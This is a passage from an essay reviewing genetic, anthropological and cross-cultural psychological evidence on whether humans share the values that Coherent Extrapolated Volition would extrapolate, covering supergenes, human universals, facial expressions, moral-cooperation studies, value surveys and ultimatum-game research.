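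Linked genes are a more serious problem for the argument. The ruff, a wading bird, has three kinds of male. Most defend small display territories. Satellite males, which usually have paler plumage, hold no territory and display beside the owners. A rare third type, the faeder, looks like a female and mates by stealth. In 2016, two research groups, led by Clemens Küpper and Sangeet Lamichhaney, traced the difference to a stretch of one chromosome. This stretch contains roughly a hundred genes and flipped end to end about four million years ago. A flipped stretch doesn't normally swap pieces with the ordinary version, so birds inherit its genes as a block, called a supergene. Satellites and faeders have different versions of it.

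The ruff's supergene violates the assumption that genes are inherited independently. A hundred genes on one block can stay together for millions of years and accumulate changes that suit one way of life. The three types of ruff have persisted despite interbreeding, even though a bird that inherits two copies of the flipped stretch dies before hatching.

In 1990, Tooby and Cosmides wrote that there was no evidence of a hundred functional genes ever having been joined in this way in humans, and that they did not expect to see it. The ruff makes their general expectation look too confident, but their claim about humans has held up better. People have flipped stretches of chromosome, including one of about 900,000 DNA letters on chromosome 17 that many Europeans carry, but nobody has shown that any of them gives carriers a different set of motives. So the argument needs an observation about humans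 as well as the theory.

### Types that do better when they are rare

Selection normally removes variation, because the better version of a gene spreads until everyone has it. But it can preserve variation when a type does better the rarer it is, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Tooby and Cosmides describe a moth that may be brown or green. Birds learn to look for whichever colour is more common, so the rarer colour survives better and becomes more frequent. Once it is the more common colour, the birds switch to it, so neither colour disappears.

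It can apply to behaviour too. In a standard model, "hawks" fight over food and "doves" back down. Suppose the food is worth 2 and losing a fight costs 10. Two hawks who meet are equally likely to win, so each gets −4 on average. A hawk who meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets nothing, while two doves get 1 each. If a fraction p of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is 2 − 6p and a dove's is 1 − p. These are equal when p is 20%. Hawks do better below that level and doves do better above it, so the population settles at one hawk to four doves.

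The biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in 1994 that evolutionary psychologists had been too quick to dismiss inherited differences of this kind, which occur in many other species. The philosopher David Buller made frequency-dependent selection part of his case against a universal human nature in *Adapting Minds* (2005). If they are right about humans, some people might have different motives from others without being damaged, and the difference could have lasted as long as the species has.

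The hawk and dove model also works if everyone has the same mind. The balance is the same if each person plays hawk a fifth of the time. People might also compare their strength, with the stronger one playing hawk and the weaker one backing down. Half of the players in these contests would then be hawks, but both behaviours would still persist. So a stable mix of the two does not show that genes determine who does what.

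Tooby and Cosmides set three conditions for anyone claiming to have found inherited human types of this sort. The traits must vary together as a package, so a single trait that people have more or less of is not enough. The package must make adaptive sense, for example by combining strength with aggression. And its advantage must fall as it becomes more common, in a way that predicts the proportions actually found. They discuss extraverts and introverts, and call it vague speculation, until somebody demonstrates it, that impulsive people need prudent ones to save them from folly and prudent people need impulsive ones to push them into risky ventures. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that met all three conditions.

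A commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* suspected that many rare personality types exist, and mentioned variants of DRD4, a gene for a dopamine receptor. But he granted that DRD4 was just one gene, and another commenter said such cases were part of the "froth" of variation that Yudkowsky had allowed for.

Wilson and Buller therefore weaken premise 1 without refuting it. Frequency-dependent selection may explain why inherited types last, but it does not stop recombination from breaking up a design that depends on many separate genes. A species needs a switch or a supergene to keep such a design intact. Either could exist in humans, and finding one that affected what people care about would weaken the case for psychological unity.

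### How fast single genes can change

Psychological unity might also fail if human populations had evolved differently since they left Africa. Sotala summarises *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, a book in which Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending argue that this has happened to a limited extent. They accept that 50,000 years is probably too short for new complex adaptations to evolve. But minor ones can spread much faster, and they think populations probably have slightly different minds as a result.

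Their best examples concern the body. According to the book, nobody in central or northern Europe had the gene for digesting milk in adulthood 7,000 to 8,000 years ago. About 25% of central Europeans had it 3,000 years ago, and about 80% of people in central and northern Europe have it today. Tooby and Cosmides had already used adult milk digestion as an example of a local adaptation simple enough for one gene to produce.

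Ancient DNA has since made a much better test possible. In *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation* (2024), Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years with 6,510 living people. They looked for gene variants that had become steadily more or less common over time, and found 347 places in the genome where selection was very probably the cause. Blood type B, for instance, rose from almost 0% to about 8% of people in 6,000 years.

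Selection has been fast and widespread in recent millennia, at least in one region. The changes are mostly shifts in how common existing variants are, and they don't point to any new organ or mental mechanism. Some also reversed. The frequency of one variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis went from about 2% to 9%, then fell back to 3%. A complex adaptation takes many steps to evolve, so it needs conditions to stay much the same for far longer than that rise and fall took.

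Some of the shifts relate to the mind. Akbari and colleagues found that combinations of variants associated today with a lower risk of schizophrenia, and others associated with more schooling, had become more common. They warn that researchers measured these traits in modern industrial societies, so it is unclear what selection favoured in the past. They also compared earlier and later inhabitants of one region, so their results do not rank living populations.

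Cochran and Harpending make a separate claim about group differences in intelligence, attributing the high average test scores of Ashkenazi Jews partly to centuries of work in moneylending and similar occupations. This claim is highly disputed, and the evidence about milk doesn't support it, because a gene for digesting milk can spread quickly without any genetic difference in intelligence between two populations.

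Tooby and Cosmides cite the finding that 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups, 8% between tribes or nations of the same race, and 7% between races. They take this as evidence that groups do not have different designs. Cochran and Harpending answer that about 70% of the genetic variation in dogs lies within breeds, yet breeds differ greatly, because many small genetic differences can all push in the same direction. Humans have not been bred the way dogs have, so the comparison shows only that the percentages can't rule out average differences between groups. Tooby and Cosmides themselves consider it unlikely that the best threshold for anger is exactly the same everywhere.

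Dogs also show how much behavior can change when existing mechanisms are adjusted. Sotala reports that male wolves pair with females and work hard to raise pups, while male dogs generally do not. Wolves became dogs around 15,000 years ago, which by Cochran and Harpending's account is too recent for complex new mechanisms to have evolved. Weakening or disabling an existing mechanism takes less time than building one. Blind cave fish are a more extreme case. According to the book, they lose their sight within a few thousand years. A human motive that stopped being useful in one population could in principle weaken or disappear in a similar way, though none of the evidence here points to a case where this has happened.

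### Whether values come from complex adaptations

Genetics can show that a complex mental mechanism is likely to be universal, but only after someone has shown that the mechanism exists. Premise 2 therefore needs support from psychology.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that our ancestors had to find mates, help relatives, detect cheats and avoid poison, and that none of this is as simple as it feels. Early AI researchers discovered how complicated a program had to be just to move half a dozen blocks around. Tooby and Cosmides extend this reasoning from knowledge to motives, such as the love between parents and children, the fear of snakes, and most people's lack of sexual interest in those they grew up with. That lack of interest seems to depend on growing up together rather than on kinship. Unrelated children raised together on Israeli kibbutzim tended to feel the same distaste for sex with one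 another as siblings do.

These examples make it plausible that some of what people value comes from evolved machinery. But Buller attacks the general picture. According to Skeptic magazine's review of the dispute, he rejects the claim that the mind is "massively modular", meaning made up of a great many separate mechanisms, each evolved for its own task. He also criticises the data behind two of the field's best-known results, David Buss's studies of jealousy in men and women, and Martin Daly and Margo Wilson's "Cinderella effect", on the mistreatment of stepchildren. The review treats modularity as an open debate within evolutionary psychology, not a dogma on which the rest of the field depends.

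All humans could share the same psychology even if Buller is right about modules. Tooby and Cosmides point out that the behaviourist B. F. Skinner and the linguist Noam Chomsky both assumed that all humans have the same innate mechanisms. Chomsky thought these included one built specifically for language, while Skinner thought they were a few general ways of learning. But the simpler and more general the shared machinery is, the more a person's values will depend on what they happen to experience, and the less anyone can infer about those values from what people share.

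Even on Tooby and Cosmides' account, the machinery does not determine everything people care about. They expect a trait to vary more the less it mattered for reproduction in the Pleistocene, the period when most human evolution took place. People differ more in their taste in hats and beliefs about gods than in their desire to keep breathing or avoid pain. Premise 2 is therefore better supported for basic drives than for religious and philosophical commitments, and many of the hardest moral disputes are about those commitments.

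### Innate and manifest psychology

Tooby and Cosmides distinguish innate psychology from manifest psychology, much as geneticists distinguish genes from visible traits. Innate psychology is the set of evolved mechanisms and developmental programmes that they think everyone shares, and this is what they mean by a universal human nature. Manifest psychology is what a person thinks, feels and does. They expect it to vary because people's circumstances differ and, to a lesser extent, because their genes do.

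Tooby and Cosmides think that everyone has the mechanism for fearing snakes, including people who aren't afraid of them, but that people differ in how much it takes to set it off. Similarly, they say that if all humans have a complex mechanism that regulates aggression, some may still inherit a "shorter fuse" than others.

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. It is therefore zero for a trait that doesn't vary, such as having two legs, however much that trait depends on genes. A mechanism that is identical in everyone can also produce heritable behaviour. Suppose everyone follows the rule "be aggressive when it is likely to work". Strong people will then fight more often than weak ones, and if strength is heritable, aggression will be too. Twin studies can measure how much people's attitudes vary with their genes,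 but they can't show by themselves whether the underlying mechanisms differ.

The genetic argument supports a common design but does not show that everyone has the same settings. Tooby and Cosmides imagine starting with identical people and making 10,000 microscopic lesions at random in each brain. The result would resemble normal genetic diversity, with slight differences in nearly every talent, taste and threshold. Most of these differences had little effect on survival, which is why selection has not removed them. But differences that matter little for reproduction could still matter for what an AI should do.

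A commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* argued that if the ability to feel pity is a complex adaptation, then everyone has it unless something has gone wrong. But the amount of pity varies greatly from person to person, so the commenter thought we can't use psychological unity to predict anything useful about how someone will respond in a given case. That goes too far, because we can predict that appeals to pity will mean something to nearly everyone, as they would not to a machine that only wanted paperclips. Still, two people may both feel pity for a murderer and for the victim's family, and disagree about the sentence because they feel it in different proportions. Neither has made a factual mistake, so extrapolation can bring them together only if at least one of them wants their own sense of proportion to change.

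## Values and moral rules found in all or nearly all societies

The genetic argument makes it likely that humans share complex mental machinery, but it can't show what people value. Anthropologists and psychologists have studied values more directly by comparing what people in different societies praise, forbid and say they live by. If societies with little contact value the same things, that is some evidence for premise 3, the claim that people with the same machinery have the same ultimate ends.

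### Brown's universals

Yudkowsky's evidence for a common human psychology includes a list of human universals that the American anthropologist Donald Brown compiled in 1989. In *Human Universals* (1991), Brown collected traits that ethnographers had found in every society they knew. The list consists mainly of behaviour and speech that a visitor could observe, and leaves out deeper features of the mind that only theory and experiments reveal. Its entries range from baby talk and antonyms to envy, etiquette and beliefs about death.

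In a later essay, Brown (2004), in *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, distinguished several kinds of universal:

- An absolute universal occurs among all peoples known to ethnography and history. Examples are myths, kinship systems and reciprocity.
- A near universal has a few known or suspected exceptions. Almost all peoples have kept dogs and known how to make fire, but a very few have not.
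- A conditional universal appears wherever some condition holds. Not every culture prefers one hand to the other, but any culture that does prefers the right.
- A statistical universal occurs in unrelated societies much more often than chance would predict. Surprisingly many languages call the pupil of the eye a little person, apparently because people see their own small reflection in other people's eyes.

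He adds the "universal pool", a limited set of options from which every society draws. For example, a small number of distinctions, such as sex and generation, account for nearly all the differences between systems of kinship terms. The 1991 list omits near and conditional universals.

Many of the universals, such as making music, are found in every society but not in every person. Coherence depends on what individual people want, so a list of such universals could make people seem more alike than they are. Yudkowsky had the same worry about the wish to be better.

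Brown admits nobody can examine every society, and that the sampling behind most claims of universality has not been rigorous. But he thinks we can learn a lot from even two societies if they are different enough. His example is the documentary *First Contact*, which uses footage that Australian prospectors shot in the 1930s when they entered an isolated valley in the New Guinea highlands. The Australians and the New Guineans had a lot in common, and they could hardly have borrowed much of it from each other.

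### Facial expressions

Yudkowsky was especially impressed that people everywhere use the same facial expressions for the same emotions. There is no obvious evolutionary reason for happy people to smile rather than do something else, so he took this agreement as startling confirmation that humans share the same wiring. He cited no source for the claim. The LessWrong wiki entry *human universal* repeats it, with a note that it needs a citation to the psychologist Paul Ekman.

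According to the University of Illinois' *Read My Face* (2009), Ekman identified six expressions in the late 1960s that he thought people in all cultures could recognise, and he visited isolated villages to confirm this. In their best-known test, from 1971, Ekman and Wallace Friesen told Fore people in highland New Guinea short stories, such as one about someone whose child had died, and asked them to pick the matching face from two or three photographs. Most people picked the expected face, though adults did not reliably tell fear from surprise.

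Critics object that this method makes agreement too easy. Someone who hears a sad story and sees three faces can rule out the smile and guess between the other two. In 2014 Maria Gendron, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues instead gave people 36 photographs of posed expressions and let them sort the faces into piles. Americans' piles came fairly close to Ekman's categories. Himba people in Namibia put the smiling faces together but mixed many of the supposedly angry, sad and disgusted ones. They also tended to describe a pile by what the people in it were doing, such as laughing or looking.

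In 2016 Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that Trobriand Islanders, who live off the coast of New Guinea, tended to match a wide-eyed gasp with anger and threat, whereas Ekman's tradition treats it as the expression of fear. This bears on an older debate, described in CARTA's *Facial Expression of Emotional State*, about whether facial expressions are involuntary signs of emotion or ways of influencing other people. In the second case, the same face could be a plea for help in one society and a warning in another.

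In a 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues reported that people scowl when they are angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

The largest recent study supports Ekman. In 2021 Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to look for 16 expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or sports, and about 70% of the pattern held across 12 regions. But the network had learned to label faces from the judgements of English speakers in India, and people who post videos online have seen many of one another's videos. In 2020 Cowen and Dacher Keltner had tried to rule out that kind of contact by studying sculptures that people in the Americas made before Europeans arrived. The blog post *Are human facial expressions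 universal in which emotions they express?* (whyevolutionistrue, 2020) takes the sculpture study as evidence of universality for a limited set of emotions. But the people who interpreted the sculpted faces were modern Westerners.

Much of the dispute is about how detailed the similarities between people are. Emotion Researcher's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science* contrasts two claims. One is that people in different cultures agree only about how pleasant and how excited a face looks. The other is that they also agree about particular emotions such as amusement.

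Yudkowsky's statement that the same expressions indicate the same emotions in every known culture is therefore too strong. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that emotions and facial expressions are linked in partly similar ways in most places. That is enough for his point about shared machinery, but we can infer very little from it about what people value.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

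*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) is the best test of shared moral values. Curry and colleagues note that Brown's book gives no data for Brown's claim that notions of generosity, hospitality and property are universal, so they treat such claims as hypotheses.

The theory of morality as cooperation holds that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. It uses game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, acting bravely, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess. Bravery and deference count as cooperative because a contest that ends when the weaker side backs down harms both sides less than a fight. The theory predicts that no society will consider any of the seven morally bad.

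Curry and colleagues tested this on an archive of ethnographies, using a sample of 60 societies from six regions. Other researchers had designed the sample to limit the influence of societies on one another. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and a trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. The team collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two members read every paragraph, and a coder who did not know the hypothesis then checked the 1,426 that seemed relevant. They found 962 moral judgements of the seven behaviours in 761 paragraphs, and 961 of those judgements were favourable.

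| Behaviour | Societies where they found approval (of 60) | Favourable judgements | Unfavourable judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 (90%) | 218 | 1 |
| Helping kin | 47 (78%) | 214 | 0 |
| Helping one's group | 44 (73%) | 127 | 0 |
| Reciprocating | 43 (72%) | 151 | 0 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 (58%) | 133 | 0 |
| Being brave | 32 (53%) | 101 | 0 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 (15%) | 17 | 0 |

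The exception was a passage about the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired people for stealing openly because it showed that they weren't intimidated by others. In seven other passages, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

The researchers found no society that condemned any of the seven, which is impressive, especially as anthropologists have usually paid more attention to differences between societies than to similarities. But the 961 out of 962 are judgements in books, not societies or people. They found approval in 264 (63%) of the 420 possible combinations of 60 societies and seven behaviours. For the rest they had no evidence either way. They think this is largely because ethnographers happened not to record the relevant views, and societies with more paragraphs in the archive did tend to show more of the seven values.

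The study's rules for reading the texts also made a favourable result more likely. A mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. The theory also allows for people condemning cooperation that gets in the way of some greater cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. This allowance is sensible, but it makes a genuine counterexample harder to recognise.

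Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies with a computer search of ethnographies for words associated with each of the seven values. They found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people obtained their food. The results matched the earlier hand coding well enough for them to consider the method valid. But the texts came from the same archive, and Oliver Scott Curry worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. Counting words is also cruder than reading, because an ethnographer may write about bravery without making clear how much people admired it.

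Both studies looked only for values that the researchers had chosen in advance, so they couldn't show how many other values people don't share. In a comment published with the 2019 study, the psychologist Paul Bloom wrote that people everywhere care about sexual morality and the treatment of the dead, which don't seem to be about cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied that many rules about sex may turn out to be rules for cooperation over mates and children. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* instead derives its categories from lists of acts that traditional societies believed would bring divine punishment. Its authors doubt that existing theories of universal morality cover the full range of moral concerns outside the West.

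### The order of values across nations

Ethnographies can show that people approve of something, but rarely how much it matters to them. Surveys are better for this. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, asked people to rate more than 50 values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). They grouped most of these values into ten types. They surveyed representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, as well as about 14,000 school teachers in 56 nations and 19,000 students in 54.

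The average order in the 13 national samples was:

1. Benevolence, which means caring for people close to oneself
2. Self-direction and universalism, which tied (universalism means concern for everyone, including strangers)
4. Security
5. Conformity
6. Achievement
7. Hedonism
8. Stimulation
9. Tradition
10. Power

Teachers and students ranked the values in nearly the same order. When Schwartz and Bardi compared each nation's ratings with the average of the others, the mean correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students (1 is a perfect match). The main exceptions were Black African samples, whose members rated conformity highest on average and gave self-direction unusually little importance, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines.

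This is better evidence for CEV than a list of things everyone approves of, because the AI would often have to weigh one good against another. But correlations of this size still allow serious disagreement. Suppose two people agree about the top two values and the bottom four. One ranks universalism third, followed by security, conformity and achievement. The other puts these four in the opposite order, so universalism, which includes concern for strangers, comes below the other three. The rank correlation between their lists is 0.88, but they might disagree bitterly about refugees.

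Schwartz and Bardi themselves warn that similar rankings can hide real differences. Benevolence ranked first among American students and a close second among teachers in Singapore. But the Americans rated universalism 1.7 standard deviations below the international average for students, and the Singaporeans rated self-direction 1.5 below the international average for teachers. The rankings are also based on averages over whole samples, so they show little about how far any two people agree. Most of the data are from around 1990, and later surveys suggest that some values have since diverged between nations.

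People who put benevolence first can also have incompatible wishes, because each cares most about a self-referring end, the welfare of their own family and friends.

### When shared values conflict

Curry and colleagues, who studied the 60 societies, could not measure how strongly people held each value or how they resolved conflicts between values. Their impression was that societies ranked the values differently. Family seemed to come before the group in some societies and after it in others. Some seemed to treat revenge as an overwhelming duty, while others put the unity of the group first. A TVOL (2018) article about the same societies was less cautious than the study. It announced "a common core of universal moral principles" and concluded that everyone agrees it is right to promote the common good.

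Apart from the passage about theft among the Chuuk, they also found 18 passages in which two of the seven values conflicted. Half of these conflicts were between helping family and helping the group. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator on the study, gives an example from China. Confucius said that a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father if the two conflict. Both knew of the other consideration and had thought about ethics for most of their lives.

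People sometimes do agree about rankings. The supplement to Curry and colleagues describes a study from the 1970s in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated how serious various offences were. They generally agreed on how far to tolerate each act, how much to punish it, and how the acts compared. So people can make coherent judgements on specific questions, at least about familiar wrongs. But agreeing that robbery is worse than some lesser offence does not settle what a son owes his father and what he owes everyone else.

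### Agreement about abstract rules

The more abstractly we describe a moral rule, the more societies have it. Curry and colleagues found that people approved of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies. But societies seemed to differ considerably in who could own things (men, women, children or chiefs) and what they could own (land, movable goods or other people). If the researchers had counted these more specific rules separately, each would have been less common. An abolitionist and a slaveholder may both believe in property rights, and the slaveholder may even appeal to them to defend slavery.

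Every society forbids murder, but "murder" means wrongful killing, so societies can still disagree about which killings are wrong. An earlier survey that Curry and colleagues cite covers vengeance by groups of kin in 168 societies. People considered such vengeance legitimate in 90 of them, including 38 where it was a moral duty, and illegitimate in the remaining 78. Someone who kills to avenge his brother might therefore be doing his duty in one society and committing murder in another, though people in both would agree that murder is wrong.

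The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented on the study, describe an experiment in which two people worked for a sum of money that they could divide equally or in proportion to the work. One person did three times as much work as the other and thought the proportional split was fairer, while the other preferred the equal split. Both cared about fairness, but each favoured the version that paid them more.

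Extrapolation might remove some of that self-interest, because many people would not want their view of fairness to depend on how much money they stood to gain. But some people would still believe that equal shares are fair, while others would believe that rewards should match contributions. These beliefs can lead to different decisions, even though both are called "fairness".

Abstract agreement is still useful. Suppose an AI were about to create a future in which nobody could help their family, keep anything they owned, or return a favour. Nearly every known moral tradition would give people a reason to object, even though these traditions differ on who owes what to whom. Such universals are therefore more useful for preventing an outcome, which requires less agreement under CEV, than for choosing one.

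### Universals that people might reject

A trait can occur everywhere without anyone thinking it is good. Brown's 1991 list of universals includes both rape and the prohibition of rape. He also counts aggression, lying, revenge and ethnocentrism (favouring one's own people) as universal. He suggests that the virulent nationalism and racism of modern times may be overgrown forms of an ethnocentrism that worked on a much smaller scale for thousands of years.

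CEV would not have to preserve all of this. If people wish they were less aggressive, extrapolation can weaken their aggression, as it weakened Fred's hatred of Steve. Schwartz and Bardi's survey somewhat supports Yudkowsky's hope that people want to be better than they are. People seek status in every society, yet on average they rate power, which includes wealth and dominance over others, as their least important guiding principle. They might say this only because it sounds good, but research in Finland and Israel found no sign that a wish to look good distorted answers to the questionnaire, and Schwartz and Bardi cite studies in which answers to the same questionnaire correlated with how people voted, cooperated and chose careers.

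The harder cases are traits that people approve of. The definitions that Curry and colleagues used for the seven behaviours include seeking revenge for an injury, siding with one's family in a dispute, giving one's own group preferential treatment, and going to war to defend it. Earlier research found that revenge was a prescribed duty in 48 of 80 cultures. A person who thinks he ought to avenge his brother doesn't regard his anger as a flaw. If more reflection wouldn't change his mind, CEV would count his wish for revenge. The target's family would presumably want to avenge that killing, so the two families would have the same moral rule but opposite wishes.

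Some people have already rejected universal values after thinking about them. Bloom says that some of his utilitarian friends see no special moral importance in kinship, and that communities of anarchists would reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues reply that such views are outliers, and may be attempts to invent new moralities that will fail because they cannot support stable cooperation. This is a fair defence of a theory about what most people believe now, but it is less reassuring for CEV, which depends on what people would believe after much more thought than most have had time for. However, these utilitarians and anarchists may have been unusual before they started reflecting, so their conclusions are not a reliable guide to what other people would conclude.

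### Where universals come from

A value that everyone shares need not come from a shared mental design. Brown attributes most universals to three causes: useful inventions that spread long ago, physical facts that every culture has noticed, and the human mind itself. The earliest humans probably had fire and cooking, and took them wherever they went. People everywhere see tiny images reflected in each other's eyes, so languages can base their words for "pupil" on that image without any inherited idea about pupils.

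Biologists face the same problem with other animals. Literary Universals' *Human Universals (1991)* (2017), a look back at Brown's book, reports that primatologists have found more than 100 behaviours in every chimpanzee population they have studied carefully. They treat behaviours found in only some populations as possibly cultural. But a behaviour found in every population may also have spread by learning, as cooking presumably did in humans.

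Cultural spread also makes the evidence harder to count, a difficulty anthropologists call Galton's problem. If two neighbouring societies got a rule from the same source, they are not independent cases of people arriving at it. The sample of 60 societies reduces this problem but, as Curry and colleagues accept, does not eliminate it. Schwartz and Bardi tested for spread between neighbours by checking whether nations resembled others in their region more than the world as a whole. African nations did, but in the four other regions with enough data, correlations within the region were only 0.01 higher on average. Recent borrowing between neighbours is therefore unlikely to explain most of the agreement, though this test can't rule out influences that reached the whole world, such as modern schooling.

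The effects of common circumstances are harder to separate from those of a common psychology. Wherever people live in groups, they have to deal with cheats, quarrels over food and the care of children. They might approve of keeping promises because they inherited a feeling about promises, or because groups that don't keep them break up. Curry and colleagues say that both biology and culture supply solutions to these problems. Bloom objects that they don't specify which parts are innate and which are learned. Schwartz and Bardi explain their ranking of values partly by human nature and partly by what societies need. They say benevolence comes first because a group depends on cooperation among close companions, and power comes last because people who pursue it often harm others.

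CEV doesn't require agreement to have any particular cause. If everyone's extrapolated volitions opposed cruelty, the AI could act on that whether the opposition came from genes, ancient customs or the demands of living together. The cause matters for predicting whether the agreement would last, since a value that people hold because of their circumstances may change when those circumstances do.

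Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest such an explanation for the African results. Most people in those samples had grown up in households of more than ten, with several generations and little privacy. In such a home, everyone has to follow many rules to get along, and a child who insists on going their own way causes trouble. If this is right, a Ugandan teacher who rates conformity above self-direction might have rated them the other way round if she had grown up in a small household. Someone extrapolating her volition would have to decide which upbringing to imagine, or find out which one she would want them to use.

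## How far values differ between cultures and between individuals

Most societies approve of courage and of helping relatives, but they could still differ a little or a lot in their other values. Researchers have measured differences between societies with games, moral dilemmas and surveys, and differences between individuals mostly by comparing twins. Their data cover present values, not extrapolated ones, so they can neither prove nor rule out that extrapolated volitions would agree. They do show how much disagreement people must explain if they argue that a shared psychology would lead to agreement.

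### Sharing money in 15 small-scale societies

In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

University students, by contrast, offer 40% to 45% on average and refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. Students in different countries play so similarly that their behaviour seemed universal until 1996, when the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried the game with the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon. The Machiguenga offered much less and refused almost no offers.

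Henrich then joined a team of economists and fieldworkers who took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. People played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. In 2001 Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, published the first results. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, gave slightly revised figures for 564 pairs of players, including these:

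| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | 4 of 20 (staged offers) |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 |

The team found no society in which people played as if they were purely self-interested. But play varied far more between these societies than it does between groups of students. Offers were higher in societies where people gained more from working together and where they bought and sold more in markets. In the 2001 analysis, these two features accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers. A person's sex, age and relative wealth had no significant effect. The 68% figure is probably not very precise, because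 there were few societies and the researchers themselves ranked them on both features.

Henrich and colleagues think people asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled. Lamalera men, who hunt whales in large canoes and have to divide the catch, made the most generous offers. Hadza hunters, who often share meat only because they fear gossip and exclusion, made low offers and refused many. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau, in New Guinea, refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. Accepting a large gift there can leave a person indebted and subordinate.

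An Au player who refuses 60% of the money may want money as much as anyone else, but fear the obligations that usually come with it. If so, people differ in their beliefs about the situation, not in their ultimate ends. Henrich and colleagues go further and conclude that preferences themselves are "shaped by the economic and social interactions of everyday life". The game alone can't show whether they are right, because each choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. A society also isn't always the right unit of comparison, since Hadza in a large camp offered 40% on average, while Hadza in smaller camps offered 27%.

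### The trouble with studying students

In 2010 Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan generalised the lesson in *The weirdest people in the world?* They pointed out that nearly all the evidence for psychologists' claims about humans in general came from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, whom they called WEIRD. In one survey of leading journals, 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population.

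This matters because WEIRD people are often at the extreme end of human variation, according to evidence collected by Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan. The differences even extend to vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equally long lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. In a study from the 1960s, American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about 20% longer than the other. San foragers from the Kalahari hardly saw the illusion.

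The warning applies when people who know mostly educated Westerners guess what any reasonable person would conclude. But researchers can also wrongly expect people elsewhere to differ in a particular way. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that farmers in a small community in Nicaragua were very willing to sacrifice one person to save several in "trolley problems". Many psychologists associate such utilitarian answers with slow, deliberate reasoning, so one might have expected them mainly from people with a lot of schooling.

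### Accidents and intentions

Most Westerners think it is much worse to poison someone deliberately than by accident. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people everywhere make this distinction. The researchers asked 322 people in ten societies to judge stories about violence, poisoning, theft and the breaking of a food taboo. Eight were small-scale societies, and the other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. The researchers varied whether the person in the story had acted deliberately, and in some stories added an excuse, such as self-defence.

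People in every society studied took intentions or circumstances into account to some degree, but people in Los Angeles and Ukraine gave them the most weight. The effect of intention was weakest on the Fijian island of Yasawa. For some offences in some societies, intentions made no difference to people's judgements.

If this reflects a difference in values, it is a deep one, because it affects whom people think they should punish. But there may be other explanations. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber criticised both the theory and the method in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes a case that shows how such results could mislead. People in Madagascar believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and that the whole community must repair the damage. An outsider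 might conclude that people there ignore intentions. Astuti and Bloch found that people there understand intentions perfectly well, including in cases of incest, but also worry about what incest would do to society, which they treat as a separate question from blame.

Many Pacific societies discourage speculation about what others are thinking. In 2019 Rita McNamara and colleagues reported that people on Yasawa, in Fiji, gave more weight to intentions after the researchers prompted them to think about thoughts. This suggests that they could judge by intentions but did so less often. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* argues that everyone judges purely by actions and outcomes in some contexts, so a society could in theory do so in all of them.

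### Forty million choices about a runaway car

The Moral Machine experiment (Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) had a much larger sample. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in size and in features such as age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing the road legally. The team collected about 40 million decisions from millions of people in 233 countries and territories.

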